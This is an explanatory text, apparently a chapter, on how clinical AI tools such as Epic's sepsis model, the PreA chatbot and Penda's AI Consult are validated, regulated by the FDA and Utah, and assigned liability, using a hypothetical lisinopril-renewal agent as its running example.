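In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that addressed several criticisms of the first and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, but its performance varied widely between them. The table shows results for each system at the threshold where the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

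| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and possibly far fewer, even though both hospitals had adjusted the model to their own records.

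Some of the variation comes from differences between patients. The model did worse at the two specialist referral centres, where cases are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the model's first version, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

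The last row of the table shows the effect of record habits. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they take and run one. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the test, so the 60% applies only to the other 70%. If none of the excluded patients had a useful warning, the model caught about 42% of all the cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

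How common the condition is also matters, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and three hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

| Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 900 | 1.1 |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 980 | 6.1 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 40 | 995 | 24.9 |

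The total number of false alarms hardly changes, but a nurse in the third hospital would see about 25 of them for each patient who needed her, which would give her good reason to stop hurrying to alarms.

Results at real hospitals don't match this table exactly, because specificity varies too. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a flagged patient there was more likely to have it than a flagged patient at Michigan. If MetroHealth had had Michigan's specificity of 83%, about 6% of its flagged patients would have had sepsis, rather than the actual 20%.

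Even within one hospital, the measured performance depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once. When every score counts separately, the AUC is 0.62, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient-level figure suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but a nurse who gets each alert by phone will experience something closer to the score-level figure.

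### Drift and software updates

All of these tests measure a model's performance at one point in time. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and was causing false alarms. The 2021 evaluation of the same model used records from before the pandemic, so it couldn't have shown the problem.

Smaller changes can have similar effects. If Ruth's laboratory gives its potassium test a new code, an agent that searches for the old code will find only results from before the change. It will miss her most recent result, even though neither the agent nor Ruth has changed.

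The software may also change. The second version of Epic's model kept the score's name and range but changed what a given score meant. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 flagged about 19% of visits under the new version. Keeping the old threshold of 6 would have produced even more alerts. The four health systems knew about the change and kept calculating the old scores in the background for comparison.

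The vendor of a clinical assistant built on an LLM can replace the underlying model without anyone at the clinic knowing, because the screen may look the same. A newer model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at one clinic's particular task, or just behave differently. For example, the old model might have passed Ruth's request to a doctor whenever her allergy list came back empty, while the new one assumes an empty list means she has no allergies. Testing the old model would not reveal this change.

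### Predictions that change their own evidence

Unlike a weather forecast, a clinical prediction is supposed to affect the outcome it predicts. If a model correctly predicts that 60 of 100 patients will get worse without early treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them, the record will show only 30 who got worse. The model will then appear to have been right about only half of the 60.

Retraining on these records can do damage. In this invented example, the hospital treats patients early when their predicted risk is above 40%, which prevents half of the cases, and the developer retrains each version only on records from when the previous version was in use.

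| Version | Risk it learned for these patients | Does it warn staff? | Patients out of 100 who get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from records before the tool | 60% | Yes | 30 |
| Second, from records of the first version's use | 30% | No | 60 |
| Third, from records of the second version's use | 60% | Yes | 30 |

The second version has learned that these patients do fairly well, but not that they do well because of the warning. Developers would normally mix old and new records, which would make the swings smaller, but the error would still be in the same direction.

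A wrong prediction can also look right because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die whatever the doctors do. They therefore withhold intensive treatment, and he dies. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) that measures of accuracy can't detect this error, because the false positive is now counted as a true positive.

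The 2026 sepsis study may have had a milder form of the problem. It counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Some patients could then count as sepsis cases partly because of the alert. Reassuringly, Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not risen after the new version arrived. But the old version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates may have been distorted in the same way.

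Hospitals can get cleaner data by running a system in shadow mode, on live cases but with its output hidden from staff. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a plan to do this with SERP, a score that estimates the risk of death for patients who arrive at an emergency department in Singapore. In past records, SERP had predicted deaths within 30 days better than the existing triage scale. For six months, the software would calculate the score alongside the nurses' usual assessment without showing it to them. If it did well, nurses could use it to move a patient up or down by one triage category. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently too, but the hospitals already depended on them for care.

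### The PreA trial in China

Researchers need trials in real care to learn what happens when doctors and patients use a tool, because tests on past records or in shadow mode cannot show this. Two large studies of LLM tools have had mostly favourable results.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Many patients in China go straight to a large hospital without a referral, so the specialist starts with no history. PreA asks about the problem on the patient's phone for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

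The trial ran in early 2025 at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to go without it.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation time | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value for coordinating care, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
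| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Consultations were 29% (about 76 seconds) shorter, but doctors spent about 11 seconds more reading the report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot on their own.

The consultation times are stronger evidence than the ratings. Doctors in the control group got a "report" that contained only the patient's age and sex, so any account of the symptoms would have beaten it. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings.

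Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's reasoning. They used 876 of the doctors' notes to train a program to tell those written after PreA from those written without it. If doctors had copied PreA's wording or diagnostic habits, the program should have been able to tell the notes apart, but it did little better than chance. Separate comparisons of history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also found no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call these results compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's output directly.

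It is good evidence against wholesale copying, which the trial had also made difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. But it can't rule out occasional deference. The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the notes and tested it on the rest. If doctors had followed a wrong suggestion in 3% of the 576 visits with PreA, the program would have had about 12 affected notes to learn from and about 6 to detect, each with a different error. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature, so it would be odd if those suggestions had no influence on their thinking.

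The trial measured time, ratings and notes, but not whether the diagnoses were right or whether patients recovered. A doctor who took three minutes and missed a cancer would therefore count as a success on the main outcome.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows another way that real data can mislead. They trained a version of PreA further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, many of them in poor or rural areas. This version gave no diagnosis in 30% of the simulated cases that needed one, and experts rated its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the original. It had learned to imitate hurried doctors, including their unfriendly tone. Local data helped adapt Epic's model to each hospital, but that model was meant to predict what happens to patients. The consultations recorded what doctors do, which is a poor target for a system meant to do better than them.

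### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, first tried reminders based on decision trees. These covered some common conditions but not the variety that its clinicians see. An early LLM assistant improved care somewhat, but Penda still had to get more clinicians to use it and to fit it into their work without causing alert fatigue.

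The resulting tool, AI Consult, runs inside the patient record. At key points in the visit, it reviews what the clinician has entered and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The clinician therefore commits to a view before seeing the AI's feedback, which may partly protect against automation bias.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. These are relative reductions. For example, if clinicians had made diagnostic errors in 30 of every 100 visits, a 16% reduction would leave about 25.

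The two groups did not differ significantly in how many patients said afterwards that they weren't feeling better, so the study can't be cited as proof that patients got healthier. The prevented errors could still have been harmful. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect in a follow-up call.

OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, ran the study with Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Using outside physicians to judge the errors reduces that concern. But the physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to document more could reduce the apparent errors without changing the care. It's hard to know how much of the 16% that explains. Still, the study took place in ordinary clinics with real patients, so it's considerably better evidence of benefit than a high benchmark score.

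### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Whether the output would have been right for many past patients | How staff would react, and whether new patients resemble the old ones |
| Shadow mode | Whether the output is right for today's patients, in data that it hasn't influenced | Whether anyone would act on it or benefit |
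| Live use without a comparison group | How many alerts staff get, how they respond, and what they complain about | Whether the tool caused any change in patients' health |
| Randomised trial | Whether the tool changed a measured outcome, on average | Outcomes that nobody measured, other settings, later versions and most rare harms |

Randomised trials are the strongest of these, but they aren't always practical. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue against one for SERP, partly because asking for consent could delay emergency care, and the sickest patients would be the least likely to agree. Those are good reasons not to randomise individual patients on arrival, but weaker objections to randomising whole departments or weeks. That would avoid some of the delay, though consent might still be an obstacle.

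A trial also tests one version of a tool. Tao and colleagues froze PreA before they enrolled the first patient, which made the result easier to interpret. A hospital that installs a later version can't assume the same result.

Most trials are too small to detect rare harms reliably. If researchers follow *n* patients and see no case of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In the PreA trial, 1,380 patients used the chatbot. Even if the researchers had looked for serious harm and found none, the true rate could have been about one in 460. At that rate, a service with a million consultations a year would harm more than 2,000 people.

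Showing that a tool makes a rare harm more common takes even more patients. Suppose a serious missed diagnosis happens in 1 in 1,000 visits without AI and 2 in 1,000 with it. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. The Swedish breast-screening trial was large enough, but PreA's was far too small.

Apart from the problem of size, trials can miss harms that appear late or elsewhere. A missed cancer may take a year to show, and by then the patient may be at another hospital. Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to come to harm. The PreA trial excluded patients over 80, people with psychological disorders, and anyone the researchers judged unsuitable for a conversation with an LLM. A hospital that offers the chatbot in its waiting room will have to decide what to do when these patients try to use it.

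## Who may grant the authority, and who answers for harm?

Ruth's clinic may have good evidence that its agent renews lisinopril safely, but evidence alone doesn't permit the agent to prescribe. In the United States, one authority decides whether a company may sell the software, another decides who may prescribe, and the clinic decides whether to use the product. None of these permissions settles in advance who must pay Ruth if a renewal harms her, so a court may have to decide.

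### Three permissions

| Permission | Who grants it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To sell the software | The FDA, if the software is a medical device that needs its authorisation | Whether the software may prescribe |
| To practise medicine or prescribe | State legislatures and licensing authorities, almost always to people | Whether a given product is good enough |
| To use the tool in a given hospital | The hospital's managers and medical staff | Whether the sale and the prescribing are lawful |

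FDA clearance would let a company market a renewal agent for a stated purpose, but it would not make the agent a licensed prescriber. Utah's agreements let an AI system prescribe as far as state regulators are concerned, but they don't decide whether the system is a device that needs FDA authorisation.

Neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press. Utah can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight lists the federal prescription requirement and the FDA's authority over devices among the limits a state cannot alter. The pilots therefore also depend on the FDA's apparent decision not to intervene, which it could reverse.

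### Software that escapes device regulation

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of that law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It is not meant to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
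2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first two conditions, software that turns a laboratory analyser's signal into Ruth's potassium level is a device, but software that reads the finished result in her EHR can qualify for the exemption. The third condition excludes software that advises patients, so a chatbot that gave Ruth the same recommendation as her doctor's software would be a device. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

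The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's reading of the conditions. The conditions themselves are in the statute and did not change. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy, called "enforcement discretion", does not make the software exempt from those rules.

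The promise depends on a clinical fact that the software may get wrong. If Ruth's agent missed her lisinopril allergy, it could present renewal as the only sensible option when the right advice would be to stop the drug.

In the other change, the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, according to the National Law Review. A correction on 29 January deleted leftover references. But the FDA still considers that such software fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, so the change matters less than it seems. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff, which seems to describe Epic's alert.

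### Can a doctor review what the software has read?

For tools based on LLMs, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the clinician any missing or unexpected data for the patient. One of its examples is a tool that reads a woman's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA still classes the tool as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose what it reads, how independent the test data were, or which variables influenced the result.

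Better disclosure would fix that example, but it may not be enough for an agent that reads a whole record. Suppose Ruth's record has 3,000 entries and her doctor needs five seconds to read each one. Reading everything the agent read would take him more than four hours. In a two-minute review, he could read 24 entries.

If the agent linked its recommendation to four entries, the doctor could check those properly, but he still wouldn't know what it had overlooked among the other 2,996. The FDA sensibly advises developers to put the most relevant information first so that they don't overwhelm the clinician, but this means the software selects the evidence the doctor uses to judge its recommendation.

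The test still suits a drug-interaction warning, where the doctor needs to know two drugs and one rule. It could also suit a renewal tool that uses a short, fixed list of inputs, such as allergies, blood pressure and potassium. It works poorly for a tool whose main benefit is that nobody has to read the record, because the review becomes less independent as the tool saves more reading.

The legal test also depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so a company can keep its software outside device regulation through design and labelling, without showing that doctors actually catch its mistakes. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A stricter rule would require the company to test whether doctors catch planted errors in the time they would have in the clinic. This matters even for modest tools, because the FDA includes patient summaries among the functions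 that can fall outside device regulation.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The paper covers devices that use LLMs and other models that generate content. It is a consultation and imposes no duties. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA would have to take further steps to turn the ideas into policy.

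Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's discussion paper in detail. The consultancy helps companies get products through FDA review and has advocated some of the same ideas since 2024, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat.

The paper assesses risk along two axes. One is what the software does, from giving neutral information, through information that directs someone to act, to action under a clinician's supervision and finally autonomous action. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. These are the FDA's examples:

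| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

This improves on a scale that measures only autonomy, because bad advice about chest pain can kill someone even if the software takes no action. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of advice that effectively directs the patient. Software for patients may also rate higher, because patients are less able to notice errors.

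An agent that renews lisinopril autonomously is harder to rate. Most mistakes would do little harm, but if it renewed the drug after Ruth's allergic reaction, taking it again could block her airway. Her agent's rating would depend on whether the FDA considered a typical error or the worst plausible one.

The FDA suggests evaluating the software before sale with methods borrowed from the testing of doctors. Developers would start with benchmarks covering ten kinds of competence in four groups. The last column applies some of them to Ruth.

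| Group | What the benchmarks would cover | What this could mean for Ruth's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, admitting uncertainty | Does the agent escalate when she mentions swollen lips? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it ask about faintness, and does it know the potassium limit? |
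| Generalisability | Consistent results, and performance across groups of patients | Does it reach the same decision on a second run? |
| Agentic competence | Planning, noticing tool errors, stopping for human approval before irreversible actions | Does it notice that its allergy search failed? |

Excessive caution would also count as a failure, so an agent couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate the final product as configured for use, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is the general-purpose model on which a product is built. Evaluating the final product is the right approach, because agents built on the same model can score very differently depending on the software and instructions around it.

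Benchmarks would lead to what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The options, from least to most rigorous, are tests on past patient data, shadow mode, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and not every product would need a prospective study.

The most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians check samples of output, and watch for drift. Innolitics argues that a pre-launch study tests only one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. That is a fair point, especially if a supplier changes the underlying model without involving the device company.

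But monitoring finds a problem only after the system has been treating patients, and detecting rare harms can take tens of thousands of patients. Monitoring can replace some of the evidence required before sale for a tool that suggests a cream for poison ivy, but much less of it for a tool that starts stroke treatment. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, while those for evaluation before sale seem to fit existing processes.

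The FDA is also asking whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. An agent could check every renewal without tiring, but if it used the same model as the system it was checking, it might miss the same problems.

A company can already get a narrow product through the existing process. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an LLM-based product with clinician supervision. The LLM handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the clinical decision. UpDoc therefore avoids the hardest question in the discussion paper, how to evaluate a system that makes the clinical decision itself.

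### Utah's promise not to enforce

In a contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews the listed drugs, as long as the company follows the agreement. Utah has not given the AI a medical licence. The promise resembles the FDA's enforcement discretion, except that it covers one company and has an end date.

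The contract also protects the doctor named on the renewal from professional discipline, but only if the doctor acts solely as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. On a literal reading, a doctor who phoned Ruth to check on her faintness would lose this protection. This makes some sense, since the doctor would then be treating her personally, but it gives doctors a reason not to call, which is odd in a system that relies on them to resolve doubts.

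Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the protection ends with it. The company can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, so the arrangement can last about two years at most. After that, the state would need another legal basis for letting the AI prescribe.

The state can make wider authority conditional on results. Holland & Knight report that before each reduction in oversight, Nolla's acne system must reach at least 95% agreement with reviewing doctors and miss no "hard stops", cases in which a patient must not receive the drug without a doctor's involvement. The fewer hard stops there are in the pilot, the weaker the second test is. If 20 of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the system caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

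Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep applies here too. The contract prevents Doctronic from using the waiver for services outside its proposal or for drugs outside the list. However, the office's director can widen the pilot by giving written approval to changes in the proposal after consulting the licensing division. The medical board can't veto those changes because it only advises, as the Utah Department of Commerce reminded board members when they asked for a halt.

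### Laws that keep a clinician in charge

Other states have instead restricted clinical AI. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with legislation on how far providers may use AI in clinical care. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use.

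These laws make someone accountable, but they can't ensure good review. A therapist who approves a plan in ten seconds might satisfy an approval rule as easily as one who spends ten minutes on it. Utah's approach has the opposite weakness because it gradually removes review while still collecting evidence about whether review is necessary.

The European Union regulates both the product and its use. Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment requires this assessment. The developer must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. A hospital must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, but it does not require a clinician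 to approve every decision. National law determines who may prescribe.

The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Some triage software may fit both descriptions. The medical-device duties may also change before they apply, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to handle them mainly through device law. In the meantime, device law still applies to medical software in Europe.

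### Insurers and coverage decisions

An insurer can affect treatment by refusing to pay for it. In a lawsuit that began in 2023, families of UnitedHealth members allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short payment for care after hospital stays, against doctors' advice. They also allege that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Even if that figure is right, the appealed denials may not represent the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. California lets insurers use AI, but since January 2025 it has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Such a rule still depends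 on the quality of the human review, one of the concerns that Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) raise in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*.

### Who pays for one wrong renewal?

Suppose Ruth's agent reads her potassium of 4.4 from two years ago and misses last month's 5.8. Her doctor signs the renewal, and she goes to the hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. Liability in the United States depends mostly on state law, and courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so the table shows likely arguments rather than settled answers.

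| Who might pay | The argument for it | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | A reasonably careful doctor would have checked the date or opened the latest results | The screen showed a normal value and gave no reason to doubt it |
| The clinic | It answers for its employee, or it set up the system or the doctor's workload carelessly | It followed the vendor's instructions and normal practice |
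| The vendor | The search was defective, or the vendor failed to warn about old results | A trained doctor made the final decision, or the clinic set up the search wrongly |
| The malpractice insurer | It has agreed to cover the doctor or the clinic | The policy excludes AI decisions, or the damages exceed its limit |

The doctor is the easiest person to hold liable because malpractice law already covers his decision and he signed the order. His defence would depend heavily on what the draft showed. If it showed "potassium 4.4" with a date two years old, he had a clear chance to notice the problem. If it showed no date, he has a better defence, though a court might still expect him to check. If the agent had flagged the 5.8 and he had overruled it, the log would be strong evidence against him. Because disagreement leaves a record, doctors might start accepting bad warnings as well as good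 ones.

The vendor is harder to hold liable. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether Ruth could sue over a defect without proving that the vendor was careless. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding approval process, but generally not over devices cleared by the easier route. Software that isn't regulated as a device has no FDA approval to cite as a defense. In the EU, new rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

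Contracts and insurance can also change who finally bears the cost after a verdict. If a jury awards Ruth $500,000 and assigns 40% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the clinic and 40% to the vendor, the vendor's share is $200,000. But if the clinic's purchase contract included an enforceable agreement to cover claims against the vendor, the clinic could have to pay that share as well. Ruth's health insurer might then claim part of her award because it paid for her hospital stay.

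At A3, no doctor has signed the order in advance, so Ruth would look first to the company. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello criticises the unclear accountability for errors and points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system. The state's contract partly addresses this criticism by making the company responsible for running and monitoring the service and by preserving any legal remedy an injured patient already has. Holland & Knight likewise conclude that the newer agreements give no protection from liability and leave the professional standard of care unchanged.

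Ruth could still sue, but she might not win. She could have to persuade a court to disregard the disclaimer, which courts have often done for medical care. The court could then have to decide what standard of care applies to software. Doctronic has reportedly bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, which would help if the policy covered her claim. The contract requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance. It does require the company to cover claims against the state agencies.

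Mello takes the problem behind the pilot seriously and argues that it deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal. She also identifies a harm that would be hard to bring to court. Doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to see patients and check for other health issues. If the AI renews Ruth's tablets, she might miss a visit at which her doctor would have found something else, even though no single renewal was wrong. The contract partly addresses this by limiting how many renewals she can get before she must see a clinician.

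### Should an AI system need a licence?

Some researchers want to regulate clinical AI more like a doctor than a device. RAPS reports that the FDA paper cites two studies that found generative AI too broad, changeable and opaque for current device rules. The studies propose examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Innolitics names a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel among the FDA paper's sources. The FDA adapts these ideas to device regulation but does not propose issuing medical licences.

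Supervised practice is the most useful part of the licensing analogy, and Utah's phases already resemble it. A licensing authority could also withdraw a system's independence if its results got worse. A licence could cover the whole service, including its escalation process and the doctors behind it, while device review concentrates on the product.

Examinations carry over less well from doctors to AI systems. A doctor who passes one has also spent years with patients, so her score is evidence of broader competence. An AI system can do well on one clinical test and badly on the next, and it can change overnight. Every copy may also have the same gaps in knowledge, so a licensed system that misunderstands potassium could make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor with that misunderstanding puts only her own patients at risk.

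A licence also works partly because a doctor fears losing it. That threat can't deter software, so the penalty would have to fall on a company. A useful licence would therefore name the responsible company, require enough insurance to compensate patients, and apply to a specific version and task. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. That would combine the first two permissions, but Ruth would still need to find out which party was liable for her harm.

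### Blame for errors that a clinician cannot catch

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The signing doctor can easily become one, because they didn't choose the agent, can't see what it left out, and may have 30 seconds for each renewal.

There is still a case for holding him responsible. He is a professional, and he can refuse to sign an order he hasn't had time to check. If he weren't responsible for what he signs, he would have less reason to check it, and the clinic could count his approval as a safeguard even though nobody was accountable for it. Ruth also benefits from having one identifiable person who must explain what happened.

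That argument works for errors he could reasonably have caught. If the old date was beside the potassium result, he should share the blame for missing it. But the argument doesn't justify blaming him for missing a fainting episode that the summary omitted, unless he had reason to search for it. There is also evidence that even experienced clinicians follow wrong advice, so it is unreasonable to design a system that depends on perfect reviewers and then blame the first one who fails.

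A fairer rule would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the error. The vendor would answer for a search that returns old results first, the clinic for a schedule that leaves no time to open the chart, and the doctor for ignoring information he was shown. Ruth shouldn't have to work out who was responsible while she is in the hospital, so the clinic could compensate her first and then recover money from the vendor or the doctor's insurer.

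The cost might discourage small clinics from using a helpful tool, especially if they can't negotiate with a large vendor. Insurance could spread some of it, but making the doctor the only one to blame would hide the cost without reducing it. A clinic that can't afford to pay for the agent's mistakes has a good reason to require approval before the agent acts.

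## How can an organisation grant, limit and withdraw authority?

A clinic that may have to pay for its agent's mistakes needs to decide exactly what the agent may do, who can stop it, and what evidence would justify giving it more freedom. Kallur quotes the central principle of the American Medical Association's framework, that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous. Ruth's clinic will therefore have to set most of the numbers itself.

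It could follow this procedure:

1. Define the task and the actions the agent may take.
2. Name a person who answers for the agent and can stop it.
3. Get evidence and suitable contract terms from the vendor.
4. Run the agent in shadow mode on the clinic's own requests.
5. Start with prior review of every renewal.
6. Widen the agent's authority only at thresholds set in advance.
7. Keep checking its decisions and report incidents.
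8. Narrow or suspend its authority when something goes wrong, and find the patients affected.

### A scope of practice for the renewal agent

A nurse's scope of practice is the set of tasks her training and licence allow her to perform. In their November 2026 viewpoint, Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software. Their "automation scope of practice" records what a system may do and under what conditions.

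*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which they wrote with Hongxia Pan, describes how to draw one up. A hospital splits the workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier. It then considers whether any task needs stricter review, for example because an error would be severe or hard to reverse. Finally, it decides who may act on the output and who must approve it.

Renewing Ruth's lisinopril involves at least five tasks: reading her record, asking her questions, deciding whether a renewal is safe, sending the order, and arranging her next blood test. An entry for the renewal agent might look like this. The limits are invented, and the clinic's doctors and pharmacists would have to set the real ones.

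| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Renew lisinopril for adults who already take it for high blood pressure |
| Current authority | A2: the agent drafts each renewal and a doctor approves it |
| Possible next step | A3, after 600 reviewed renewals with no serious error |
| May read | The requesting patient's allergies, diagnoses, medicines, blood pressures, and kidney and potassium results |
| May order | The same drug at the same dose, for up to 90 days |
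| Must find first | Normal potassium and stable kidney function within 12 months, an acceptable blood pressure within 6 months, and a completed allergy search that shows no reaction to this type of drug |
| Must ask about | Faintness, swelling of the face or lips, new medicines, pregnancy |
| Must pass to a doctor | Anything missing, conflicting or outside the limits, any "yes" to those questions, and any patient who asks for a doctor |
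| Repeats | No more than two renewals before the patient sees a clinician |
| Owner | The clinic's medical director, with a named deputy |
| Version | The exact model, instructions and rules; any change requires new tests |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval |

The entry covers a single drug because other drugs need different conditions. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed laboratory tests for some drugs and a doctor's visit at day 90 for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that.

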